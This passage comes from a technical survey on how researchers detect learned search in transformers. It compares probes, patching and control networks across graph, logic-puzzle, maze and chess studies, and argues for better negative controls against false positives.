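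Ye and colleagues conclude that heuristics had come to dominate the networks' predictions. That is fair for the chains and cliques, but it seems too strong for the random graphs. By a rough calculation, about half of these random graphs contain two vertices joined only to each other. Each vertex in that separate pair has one neighbour, as does each dead end in the large cluster. A rule that uses only degrees and direct edges therefore gives the same answer for two dead ends in the cluster, which are connected, as for a dead end and a vertex from the separate pair, which aren't. Ye and colleagues counted a graph as correct only if the network was right about every pair of vertices, so such a rule would fail on about half of the held-out graphs. The trained networks made almost no mistakes on the held-out graphs, so they must have been using something more, and some of it was probably real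 composition.

The all-or-nothing score may also overstate the failure. A graph with 20 vertices has 190 pairs of vertices, so a network that was right on 99% of pairs, with independent errors, would get a whole graph right only about 15% of the time.

### How the training graphs select the method

Early in training both channels grow, because almost any increase in the "connected" score helps on connected pairs. In a one-layer run this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the heuristic channel's false connections on disconnected graphs push *B* down, while its correct guesses on connected graphs push it up. If all distances are within 3^L, the algorithmic channel can learn to handle the connected pairs by itself, which leaves little to push *B* up. A connected graph with a longer distance contains pairs that only the heuristic channel can score, so training on it strengthens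 that channel.

Ye and colleagues prove that *B* goes to zero, assuming that the downward push outweighs the upward one on average. For graphs beyond the limit, they show that training moves *B* away from zero but not that *A* disappears, so their result doesn't guarantee a heuristic-only network.

In experiments, they measured each channel's share of the squared weights. When they trained a one-layer model on random eight-vertex graphs of any diameter, the heuristic share rose and then fell. When they kept only graphs of diameter three or less, the algorithmic share rose to nearly 100%. Keeping only graphs of diameter two or less gave worse results because the model then handled short chains but failed on longer ones, so the training data has to include graphs at the limit of three.

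A few graphs beyond the limit did little harm. The model still made perfect predictions on separate chains whenever the algorithmic channel had more than about 90% of the weight. So a network can pass this test while part of its weights still counts degrees. Mixtures are probably the normal result of training on unfiltered random graphs, because these usually include distances the network can't cover.

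The filter also worked on standard transformers. A two-layer network trained only on graphs of diameter nine or less generalized to the two chains and also did better on the two cliques. The filtered and unfiltered networks form a matched pair, with the same architecture, task and graph generator. The filtered network is a good positive control, but the unfiltered one is a doubtful negative control because it probably composes edges on ordinary random graphs. A sound method should find less search in the unfiltered network than in the filtered one, though not necessarily none. With the simplified model, an experimenter could also delete *A* ⊗ *I* from the trained weights, which would leave a less accurate network that only counts.

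### Logic puzzles with a statistical giveaway

Researchers had found similar shortcuts before anyone could read them from the weights. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, an early transformer language model, on simple logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and asks whether a given statement follows. A rule with one condition works like a directed edge, so a proof resembles a path, with extra requirements where a rule has several conditions.

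"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" describes a version of BERT whose weights were set by hand so that each layer performed one step of reasoning. This version solved every logic puzzle up to ten steps deep. The paper also reports training ordinary copies of BERT on 560,000 puzzles, generated in one of two ways. The "rules first" method drew facts and rules at random and worked out the answers. The "answers first" method chose which statements were true and then drew rules that fitted. Both methods can generate every possible puzzle, so a network that had learned the logic should do well on puzzles from either.

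| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

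Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to statistical cues. In the "rules first" data, a statement was true more than half the time if the puzzle had over 40 rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so some cue of this kind exists in almost any such dataset. Graphs have the same property, because adding an edge never disconnects two vertices. Zhang and colleagues balanced the number of rules, but they argue that there may be countless other cues and that removing them all at once takes a lot of computation.

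They conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The table supports this better for the network trained on "answers first" puzzles, which scored near chance on two-step puzzles of the other kind despite scoring 99.9% on the kind it was trained on. The network trained on "rules first" puzzles still scored 99.3% at two steps and 90.4% at four, as one would expect if it composed a few steps correctly and relied on cues for the rest. The "answers first" network would therefore be the better candidate for a negative control.

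### A shortcut that fails at the first step

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the original path-star task, in which the prompt contains the graph and the network writes out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. During training, the network predicts each vertex after seeing the correct path up to that point (teacher forcing). After the first step, each vertex has only one onward edge, so the network can find the next vertex by looking up that edge in the prompt, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues.

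The shortcut doesn't work at the centre, where several paths begin. Networks trained on 200,000 examples fitted their training data perfectly, but on new graphs with *d* paths they chose the right first step only about one time in *d*. Some runs lasted 500 passes through the data, to test whether the networks were merely slow to generalize. The shortcut can't supply the first steps of the training examples either, so the networks presumably memorized those steps.

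Bachmann and Nagarajan also tested for the shortcut directly by giving the network a random first step and letting it continue. It followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not the goal was there, except on stars with many paths, where training was difficult. This result is much better evidence of the shortcut than a low score, because they had predicted the wrong answers.

They attribute the failure to a loss of useful training signal. Once the network predicts the later vertices with the shortcut, only the prediction of the first vertex can still train it to search, and that signal is useful only if every step of the search is already right. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, training would have to find one combination among 100,000.

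Two changes to the training helped. The first hid the correct path during training, so the network had to produce all of it from the prompt. Networks usually failed to fit even the training data this way, but they generalized well on some easier graphs. The second had the network write the path backwards from the goal, and even networks trained from scratch then solved the task. Each vertex on the way back has a single predecessor, so the network can find the whole path by looking up one edge at a time. Such a network may be an unusually good negative control for internal search because it gives correct routes without needing to look ahead, though someone would still have to check that it uses these lookups.

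Later work has narrowed the conclusion. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) re-examines the explanation as a hypothesis and notes that hiding the path did not work consistently. Next-token training did work on Noroozizadeh and colleagues' in-weights star, although on large graphs it was important to train on every edge in both directions. The failure is therefore specific to one way of presenting the task, which experimenters can still use to make a network that guesses the first step.

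### Reachability learned from past routes

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied a fixed graph stored in the network's weights. Each training example gave a start, a goal and a complete route. They point out that a network can produce a valid route using only two tables, one listing the edges and the other listing which vertices can reach which goals. At each step, the network picks a neighbour of the current vertex that can reach the goal. They prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can store both tables and follow this rule.

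Training fills the second table only partly. In a simplified one-layer model, the score for moving to a vertex is the sum of two numbers, one that depends on the current vertex and one that depends on the goal. Wang, Shen and colleagues show that gradient descent keeps lowering the second number for any vertex that never appears after the start on a training route to that goal. The network therefore learns which vertices have been on the way to a goal, but doesn't combine routes to infer which other vertices lead there.

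This fails on the seven-edge graph if the training routes include S-A-C and A-C-G, along with some that pass through B, but none that go from S to G. The table records that A leads to C, but not that A leads to G, because A was the start of A-C-G. For a route from S to G, the table therefore gives no basis for choosing A over B, although every edge of S-A-C-G appeared in training.

In experiments by Wang, Shen and colleagues, transformers were highly accurate overall, but accuracy dropped significantly when the only path from start to goal combined segments of different training routes. The researchers also recovered the edge table and the incomplete reachability table from the weights. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the same kind of task to study networks that learn to predict several vertices at once.

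These networks are better negative controls for search detection than the others. They answer many unseen questions correctly and contain information about which vertices lead to the goal, but they compute that information with two lookups and an addition. A probe for reachability would probably succeed on them even though they don't search.

### When training should produce search

The results on connectivity suggest that a network will learn to compose edges if it is deep enough for the distances in its training graphs and some of those graphs need all of that depth. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can produce search under quite different conditions, for networks that write out a depth-first search. At each step, such a network moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise goes back to the vertex it came from.

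Ma and Sojoudi's training data is one small graph with its vertices relabelled in every possible way. The written trace visits the neighbours of a central vertex in turn and steps back after each. They fix the first of the two layers in advance and start the trainable weights of the second small and slightly uneven. If those weights all start equal, the part that steps back may never become active. They prove that, under these conditions, the error shrinks towards zero on every graph with the same number of vertices. They checked this on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs, and the trained rule eventually chose a valid move in all of them.

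A path-star training example contains only the correct path, so its first step depends on edges that the network hasn't yet had to follow. A depth-first trace also includes wrong turns and returns, so the network can choose each move from the current vertex's edges and the list of vertices already visited.

But this also means the network doesn't use the goal to choose between unvisited neighbours. Starting from S, it may go to B and explore D, E and F before it tries A. It composes edges in the text it writes and doesn't look ahead before its first move. A method that found lookahead in the network's activations at S would be wrong, even though the network reaches G. The network is therefore a positive control for methods that examine the written trace and a negative control for methods that examine a single step.

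### What certifies a heuristic

An adversarial graph makes the suspected cue give the wrong answer, as the two cliques do for degree counting. Testing on such graphs works for any network because it needs only inputs and outputs. The result is convincing when the network makes the mistake the cue predicts. For degree counting, that mistake is labeling vertices in different cliques as connected, so an experimenter should report which pairs were wrong as well as the overall score. Failing the test doesn't show that the network never composes edges, since a network that mixes the heuristic with search can fail on cliques and still search on ordinary graphs.

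A depth bound can prove that a heuristic contributed to particular answers. In a one-layer version of the simplified model with nonnegative weights, the algorithmic channel alone can't connect two vertices that are four steps apart. If the network correctly calls them connected, the heuristic channel must have contributed. But the network may still have joined some of the edges, and a method that detects those joins would be right. For standard transformers, the limit of 3^L comes from measurements, so a correct answer beyond it is only strong evidence that a heuristic contributed.

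Some other depth results are less useful as certificates. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a single attention layer can always find the one edge leaving a given vertex only if its size (heads × width × bits of precision) grows in proportion to the number of listed edges. A smaller layer must fail on some list, but it may be right on nearly all others, so this bound can't classify any individual answer.

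Readable weights give the strongest proof that a network can't join edges. If *A* is zero in every layer of the simplified model, the model can't compare neighbourhoods and can't join edges on any graph. Trained models rarely reach zero, though, and a channel's share of the weights isn't the same as its influence on the answer. The experiments show that an algorithmic share of about 90% is enough for perfect predictions on chains, but not how small the share must be before a model stops joining edges.

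A standard transformer doesn't divide into separate channels as cleanly as the simplified models do. Showing from its weights that it does no search would require the same interpretability methods that the control is supposed to test, which would be circular. An experimenter has to rely instead on adversarial graphs with errors predicted in advance, with questions beyond the measured depth limit as supporting evidence. The simplified models can serve as a separate check, because removing their algorithmic channel guarantees that no search remains.

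## Negative controls in published reports of learned search

When researchers report that a network has learned to search, they usually compare it with a simpler baseline, such as the raw input or a network with random weights. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, came closest to a proper negative control. They built a method that detects one search algorithm and ran it on both trained networks and an untrained one.

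### Three kinds of training graph

The task is the one from the seven-edge example, with a new graph without cycles listed in each input. Saparov and colleagues calculate the lookahead as

*L* = min{|*P*|, maxᵢ |*Sᵢ*|},

where *P* is the path from start to goal, the *Sᵢ* are the paths from the start that don't overlap with it, and the bars count steps. In the seven-edge graph, the right path S-A-C-G and the longest wrong path S-B-D-E both have three steps, so *L* is 3.

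They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million graphs of up to 41 vertices, generated in three ways. According to the paper's appendix, they made the "naive" graphs by ordering the vertices and giving each one between one and four parents from the earlier ones. The lookahead in these graphs is usually 1 or 2 and almost never above 6.

The "star" graphs are path-stars, the type of graph on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks learned a shortcut. *Excessive Supervision and Shortcuts Prevent In-Domain Learning of Trivial Graph Search* attributes that shortcut to excess training signal. Saparov and colleagues' networks predict only the first step, so they get no such signal from later steps.

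The "balanced" graphs are meant to make heuristics useless. Each begins as a chain of *L* edges from start to goal, with wrong branches of about the same length. A network could exploit the fact that the start is then the only vertex with no incoming edge, so Saparov and colleagues add extra vertices with random connections and a chain that leads into the start. All lookaheads from 1 to 20 are equally common.

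The network trained on balanced graphs was at least 96% accurate at every lookahead. The network trained on naive graphs was at least 93% accurate up to a lookahead of 4, but only 26% at 5. From 14 upwards it scored about 50%, probably by guessing between two branches, because a graph of 41 vertices has no room for a third branch of that length.

### Detecting path merging

Saparov and colleagues suspected that their networks search from every vertex at once. For each vertex, the network would store a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer would merge overlapping sets. In the seven-edge graph, A's set would start as {A, C} and C's as {C, G}. Both sets contain C, so a layer can add C's set to A's, which then includes G. The sets can double in size with every layer, and the network could equally run the process backwards from the goal.

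To look for this algorithm, they examined the network's attention, which copies information from one position in the input to another. An attention weight sets how much each position copies from each of the others. A network with six layers and 128 input positions has 6 × 128² = 98,304 such weights for every input. The method has five steps:

1. In the last layer, they set each attention weight at the final position to zero, and then to a large value. If either change lowers the score (logit) of the network's answer by more than 0.4, they mark the weight as important. When no weight qualifies, they take the ones that lower the score most.
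2. In the earlier layers, they change every weight in the same two ways. They mark it if the change lowers the answer's score by more than 0.4, or if it shifts the logarithm of an important last-layer weight by more than √*d*/20, where *d* is the width of the model.
3. For each important weight, they find the parts of the input it depends on. They replace one vertex label with an unused label, or blank out the code for one position, and recompute the match between the two positions that the weight connects. A shift of more than √*d*/10 in the expected direction counts as dependence.
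4. They rebuild the computation from the first layer upwards. At first, each position contains only its own label and place in the input. A copying operation is explainable if both positions already contain everything it depends on, and the receiving position then gains those features. They discard operations with no explainable route to the answer.
5. They keep the operations that merge reachable sets, along with those that copy from vertices reachable from the start or the goal. They count the input as explained by path merging if an unbroken sequence of merges connects every vertex on the correct path to the final position.

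They applied this to 2,000 unseen inputs, with 100 naive and 100 balanced graphs for each lookahead from 1 to 19. The table gives some of the results on balanced graphs and each network's accuracy on a separate test.

| Training graphs | Measure | Lookahead 1 | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | Correct answers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
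| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | Path merging detected | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 92% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | Correct answers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | Path merging detected | 76% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| Naive | Correct answers | 99% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 52% |
| Naive | Path merging detected | 100% | 97% | 88% | 59% | 67% |
| None (untrained network) | Path merging detected | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

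In the untrained network, the method detected path merging in 10 of the 2,000 inputs. Five were naive graphs and five were balanced graphs with a lookahead of 1, where the correct path is a single edge and a chain can easily arise by chance. Saparov and colleagues call the method "highly specific", meaning that it rarely detects the algorithm in a network that lacks it.

The result rules out the dead-salmon error. With nearly 100,000 weights to test for each input, loose thresholds could have produced chains of merges from noise, but they almost never did. However, testing one untrained network doesn't establish how often the method would be wrong about trained ones. An untrained network's answer probably depends only slightly on any one attention weight, which leaves little for the later steps to analyze. In a network that memorizes or counts degrees, training has made some of the weights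 matter, and these could easily pass the thresholds.

### Detections where the network fails

The network trained on naive graphs is a harder test. At a lookahead of 5, it answered 74% of the inputs wrongly, but the method detected path merging in 88%. Even if those detections included every correct answer, roughly 62% of the inputs would have both a detection and a wrong answer. Similarly, the network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 was guessing at a lookahead of 19, but the method still detected path merging in 84% of inputs.

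These detections aren't necessarily false positives. The naive network was almost perfect up to a lookahead of 4, so it probably composes edges, and it may keep doing so on harder graphs without getting far enough to choose correctly. The method looks for merges only along the correct path, so a network that merges along every branch and then picks the wrong one would still count as explained. The detections are therefore reasonable evidence that the network composed edges, but weak evidence that this produced its answer. One could check by looking for equally complete chains along the wrong branches.

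A second measure, the share of merges that were "maximal", cannot by itself distinguish successful search from failure. Saparov and colleagues counted a merge as maximal if it combined the largest sets available in that layer. In the naive network, this share fell from 47% at a lookahead of 4 to 23% at 5, where its accuracy collapsed. But it was only 18% at a lookahead of 1, where the network was nearly always right. In the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, it was 78% at 19, where the network was guessing.

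The method also fails to explain some correct answers. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 got every input with a lookahead of 1 right, but the method explained only 76% of them. The network might have used a simpler rule on these inputs, since the goal is next to the start. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

The paper gives no detection results for the network trained on star graphs. That network would have made a poor negative control anyway, because it was at least 92% accurate on balanced graphs at every lookahead, which it could hardly have achieved without joining edges. Its accuracy on naive graphs was only 65%, so it had learned something less general than the network trained on balanced graphs had.

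### Comparing with the raw input

The raw input is a common baseline for probes. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues used it in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), which studies a six-layer transformer that finds the path from the root of a 16-vertex tree to one of its leaves. The network found the entire path correctly in 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. The paper concludes that the network starts at the goal and climbs one level per layer, for up to five levels. On longer paths, the network also climbs from other vertices, stores the resulting pieces of path at positions it doesn't otherwise need, and joins them.

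To climb, the network needs both ends of an edge at one position, but the prompt lists them as separate tokens. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe to recover the whole edge from the position of its second token. The probe's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect probe, was 0.11 on the raw input and 1.00 after the first layer. The score of a probe for the goal at the positions along the path rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

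So the network had clearly moved the information there. This isn't yet evidence of search, because a network that counts degrees or matches whole graphs to stored answers might also copy both ends of an edge to one position. The baseline is also rather easy to beat, because it covers only what one position contains before any copying, and even random attention copies something. Comparing the result with an untrained network would show how much of the rise comes from training.

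The stored pieces of path are closer to search, but the evidence for them has no such baseline. A probe recovered them after the fourth layer with an F1 score of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues had used the network's own attention to work out which piece each position should contain. The heads attended almost entirely to single positions, so where they attended nearly determines what they copied. The probe might therefore do well on any network that copies this way, regardless of how the network uses what it copies.

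They also tested the climb by causal scrubbing, a strict form of patching. If the head in layer ℓ writes down the vertex ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between trees that have the same vertex there. They swapped the outputs and scored the result as

(*L*_scrubbed − *L*_random) / (*L*_model − *L*_random),

where each *L* is a prediction error. The "random" model gives every answer the same score, so it sets the zero point of the scale and isn't a control network. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept nearly 100% of its performance.

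A head that does nothing would also score 100%, since swapping its output changes nothing. A degree-counting network with idle heads would therefore pass this test, so the test should be paired with a swap that is expected to cause errors. On longer paths, the swaps in the last two layers did make the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so those two heads matter there.

Brinkmann and colleagues' best negative control is the same network's performance on short paths, where it shouldn't need the stored pieces of path. When they replaced those pieces with activations from another tree, the answers didn't change for paths of up to four steps and hardly changed at five. Performance dropped significantly on longer paths. The short paths therefore control for damage that patching does by itself, but they don't show what effect patching would have in a network that never searches.

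This network also contains a heuristic. When the network can't climb far enough, its last two layers favour children of the current vertex that aren't leaves, which works fairly well on long paths. Probes on the final layer recovered the children and the leaves with F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.96, about as well as probes recovered the information used in the search.

### Mazes and the difference between a map and a route

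In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) looked for a map of the maze inside the network. The network's input lists the open connections between neighbouring squares. For each square and direction, they trained a probe to predict whether there was a wall. All the probes read the same token, which marks the beginning of the route. In their best network, the probes on the second layer reconstructed mazes closely.

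That token is identical in every maze, so its raw input contains nothing about the walls. A probe can still exceed 50% accuracy by learning which answer is more common. In a 6 × 6 maze without loops, 35 of the 60 possible connections are open. Guessing "wall" along the outer edge and "open" everywhere else would be right for 94 of the 144 combinations of square and direction, or 65%, which is the baseline for a maze of this size. An untrained network would probably exceed it too, because attention that averages over the whole list would carry information about how often each square appears, and therefore how many openings it has.

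Ivanitskiy and colleagues also compared stages of training and found that the map became easier to decode around the times when the networks' ability to generalize improved rapidly. This suggests that the map is useful. But a map only restates the list of edges, and a network that uses a rule of thumb about the layout might need one, just as a searching network does.

A later study, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), describes the map in finer detail. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features, and identifies features that encode single connections, such as the one between squares (4,4) and (4,5). These connections are also edges, and evidence of search would have to involve something that isn't in the list of edges, such as which of two openings leads to the target.

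The maze study also produced a network that could have served as a control. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained a smaller transformer only on mazes without forks, where it chooses a direction once and then follows the corridor one connection at a time. On mazes with forks, 94.5% of its routes ended at the target, but only 37.5% avoided crossing walls and 24.2% were exactly right. The larger network, which had trained on mazes with forks, got 82.4% exactly right.

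Both networks produced routes that reached the target at about the same rate, but the smaller one's routes often went through walls. Ivanitskiy and colleagues scored the contributions of the smaller network's attention heads and found one that attends to squares a single open step away, which means it looks up edges without joining them.

This network may search a little, so it is not a certified negative control. It chose the right first direction in 71.5% of the mazes without forks, where guessing between two open directions would be right half the time. Even so, comparing wall-probe results from both networks would be a better test than comparing either network with a randomly weighted one.

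### Comparing with a weaker player

The best-known claim of learned search outside toy problems concerns Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for every legal move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program that normally uses it. They patched the activations for individual squares, disabled attention heads, and trained a probe that predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

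Patching required pairs of positions that differ in a way that matters for the best move, and a weaker chess model generated the altered positions automatically. A weaker model can help find alterations too subtle for crude rules to detect, which makes such rules a less likely explanation for the effect. But Leela may have better heuristics than the weaker model, and these alterations could affect those heuristics too.

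Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network might play forks because it recognizes the pattern, without working out what follows. The knight will usually capture one of the two pieces, so a probe could predict the later move from the pattern alone. To know how much of the probe's 92% accuracy comes from patterns, one would need a network that plays these positions well and is known not to look ahead. Nobody seems to know how to make one for chess.

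The choice of positions makes this harder to judge. Jenner and colleagues selected tactical puzzles that have one best line and are difficult to evaluate without considering later moves. That choice makes sense for finding look-ahead if it exists, but it leaves out positions where a familiar pattern is enough, on which a sound method should detect little or no look-ahead.

Later work has studied the same network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines the 15-layer version, with about 109 million parameters, that Jenner and colleagues had adapted to see only the current position. Experiments on this network can show whether the original findings are reliable and how far they extend, but not how often the methods would indicate look-ahead in a network that has none.

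*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network appears to "forget", and argues that learned priors override look-ahead there. The dataset includes a puzzle only if the network gives each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves have been played. This filter is meant to exclude cases where look-ahead was absent from the start. But it tests whether the network can find each move when the position arises, which gets easier as the remaining line gets shorter. A network that recognizes patterns could pass this test without having foreseen any of the moves.

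### Comparing with a rival algorithm

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) instead proposed another way their network might work. They trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in graphs of up to 10 vertices, with each graph given in the prompt as a list of edges. The model reached 99.42% accuracy on graphs absent from its training data. They found no evidence of the step-by-step methods in textbooks or of the kind of climb that Brinkmann and colleagues had described.

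The network's first layer gives each edge a position in a space where edges that are close in the graph tend to be close too. In the second layer, some heads attend to the edges at the current vertex and others to the edges at the goal. Cohen and colleagues turned this method into an ordinary program, with no neural network, that calculates such positions and repeatedly moves to the nearest edge. The program was right 99.32% of the time.

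A network can therefore answer almost perfectly on new graphs, and even attend to the right edges, without tracing a path. This may not count as a failure to search, because the positions depend on the whole graph. The network must combine many edges while it reads the prompt, which a broad reading of "composing edges" would include. Like networks with geometric memory, these networks are too hard to classify to serve as negative controls.

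The program's similar accuracy is also weak evidence that the transformer works the same way, because many methods could score above 99% on graphs this small. Failures on the same graphs would be stronger evidence.

### Which false positives each comparison can expose

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saparov and colleagues, path merging | One untrained network | Detected in 10 of 2,000 inputs |
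| Brinkmann and colleagues, edge probe | Raw input | F1 of 0.11, against 1.00 after one layer |
| Brinkmann and colleagues, probe for pieces of path | None beside it | F1 of 0.93 |
| Brinkmann and colleagues, patching of those pieces | Short paths in the same network | No effect up to four steps |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, wall probes | Stages of training | Map clearer as generalization improved |
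| Jenner and colleagues, patching | Weaker model, used to alter positions | No separate score |
| Cohen and colleagues, shortest paths | Rival algorithm | 99.32%, against 99.42% for the network |

An untrained network exposes errors that come from the architecture, the input format, or a method flexible enough to find structure in noise, but not errors that arise only after training. A raw-input baseline shows whether a probe reads information already present in the input, but not whether it reads something the network computed for another purpose. Comparing short paths with long ones shows whether patching is simply destructive. A weaker model controls for the heuristics it shares with the stronger one.

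None of these comparisons uses a trained network that is known to answer correctly without searching.

Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks from different random starting weights for each of several graph sizes, and on larger graphs very few learned the task. Using the failed networks as controls would be an easy improvement. They have the same architecture and training data as the successful ones, so they would be a closer match than an untrained network. They wouldn't replace a memorizing network, because they don't answer well and might contain part of a search circuit. But the code is public, and running the detector on the failed networks would at least show whether it responds to search or just to training.

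## Probes tested on networks that do not search

A probe for the distance to the goal can score well on a network that never computes that distance. The distance is a function of the input, so a probe with enough capacity can compute or memorize it from any activations that preserve the input. The network may also encode something close to the distance without using it, which is harder to rule out.

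### A distance probe on the lookup table

As an illustration, suppose a network stores the 14-row table for the seven-edge graph by giving each start-goal pair its own direction. The activation for the first pair is a 1 followed by 13 zeros, the second pair has its 1 in second place, and so on. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. If each weight equals the distance for its corresponding pair, the probe outputs 1 for S to A, 3 for S to G, and the correct distance for the other 12 pairs.

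Shuffling the 14 distances among the pairs before fitting the probe would not worsen the fit, because the weights can take the shuffled values instead. The perfect score therefore shows only that the network distinguishes between its questions.

Testing the probe on new examples may not reveal this. Suppose an experimenter asks each question 100 times with different filler text, which barely changes the activations, and trains the probe on a random 80% of the 1,400 examples. Every pair will almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets, so the probe scores 100% on the test set with both real and shuffled distances.

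To expose the problem, the experimenter has to split the data by pair, so that all 100 examples of a pair are in either the training set or the test set. The weight for a held-out pair is then multiplied by zero in every training example, so training never changes it. The probe can only guess the most common distance, 1. When one pair is held out at a time, this guess is right for 7 of the 14 pairs, with or without a shuffle.

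Probes on real language models often memorize in this way. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports on 1,272 probes, of which 591 ranked the right answer in their top ten at least 95% of the time on their training data. On test data, 165 of those 591 did so at least half the time, and the other 426 did so less than 10% of the time.

Splitting the training and test data by start-goal pair isn't enough if the network represents the start and the goal separately. Only one route leads from S to each vertex of the seven-edge graph, so the distance along a route is the difference between the depths of its two ends, measured from S. A linear probe can store one number for each start and one for each goal. Suppose the training data include the distances from A to C (1), S to C (2) and A to G (2). Changing the start from A to S adds one step for C, so the probe also adds one for G and outputs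 the correct distance, 3, for the unseen pair S and G.

When one pair is held out at a time, the remaining pairs determine the right answer in this way for 10 of the 14. Each of the other four contains a vertex that does not have the same role in any other pair. The probe learned the depths from its training labels and got only the names of the start and goal from the network.

Holding out whole vertices, such as every pair whose goal is G, prevents this. On graphs with several routes between vertices, distances are less simply related to depths, but a probe can still learn that some goals tend to be far away.

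### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned the shuffling test into a standard measurement. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word in news text. Their control task assigned each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

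| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 points on the random one, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control (93.0%) than on the real data (92.3%).

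For the lookup table, the pairs take the place of the words. The experimenter should give each pair one random distance and use it in all 100 examples. If each example had its own random distance, the probe could not predict the test labels, and this failure would make it look selective even though it had memorized the table.

A control task with shuffled labels adds little once the data are split by pair. Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on a control task can't exceed chance for words that are missing from the probe's training data. With held-out pairs, the control score must therefore be near chance, so selectivity only measures how far the real score is above chance.

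Recent papers differ in their use of control tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still reports selectivity, but for some tasks its training and test sets share no word sequences, so memorizing the training sequences doesn't help the control probe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for character counts, argues that control tasks don't apply when the test words are new and the answer can't be inferred from a word's identity.

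The second of those conditions matters for search. In the example with separate directions for start and goal, the probe gets at least 10 of the 14 held-out distances right, while a probe trained on shuffled distances should do no better than chance. Selectivity is clearly positive even though the network represents only the start and goal, so an experimenter who relied on selectivity would report a false positive.

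*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task itself hardly resembles language, because the best possible model for it is a pure memorizer that guesses the most frequent tag for new words. This objection is weaker here, since the experimenter wants to detect pure memorizers.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompting method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, though another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. In the lookup table, for example, separate directions make memorization easy even for a linear probe, so low selectivity may reflect the network's activations as much as the probe's capacity.

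Shuffling labels only among examples that share a known cue can control for that cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed. Success is more common early in the model's written reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

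On graphs, an experimenter could shuffle distances only among questions that share a cue, such as the goal's depth or the degrees of the start's neighbours. A probe that beats this control is detecting something besides the cue, but the control only covers cues the experimenter has thought of.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, and argues that this doesn't require tuning the probe. When each pair has its own direction, knowing some distances doesn't help predict the others. The 14 distances would therefore take about 20 bits to transmit whether they were real or shuffled, and this would reveal the memorization without a held-out set. The measure would still give a good score to a probe that had learned the vertices' depths, since a few depths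 describe many distances.

### Probing networks with random weights

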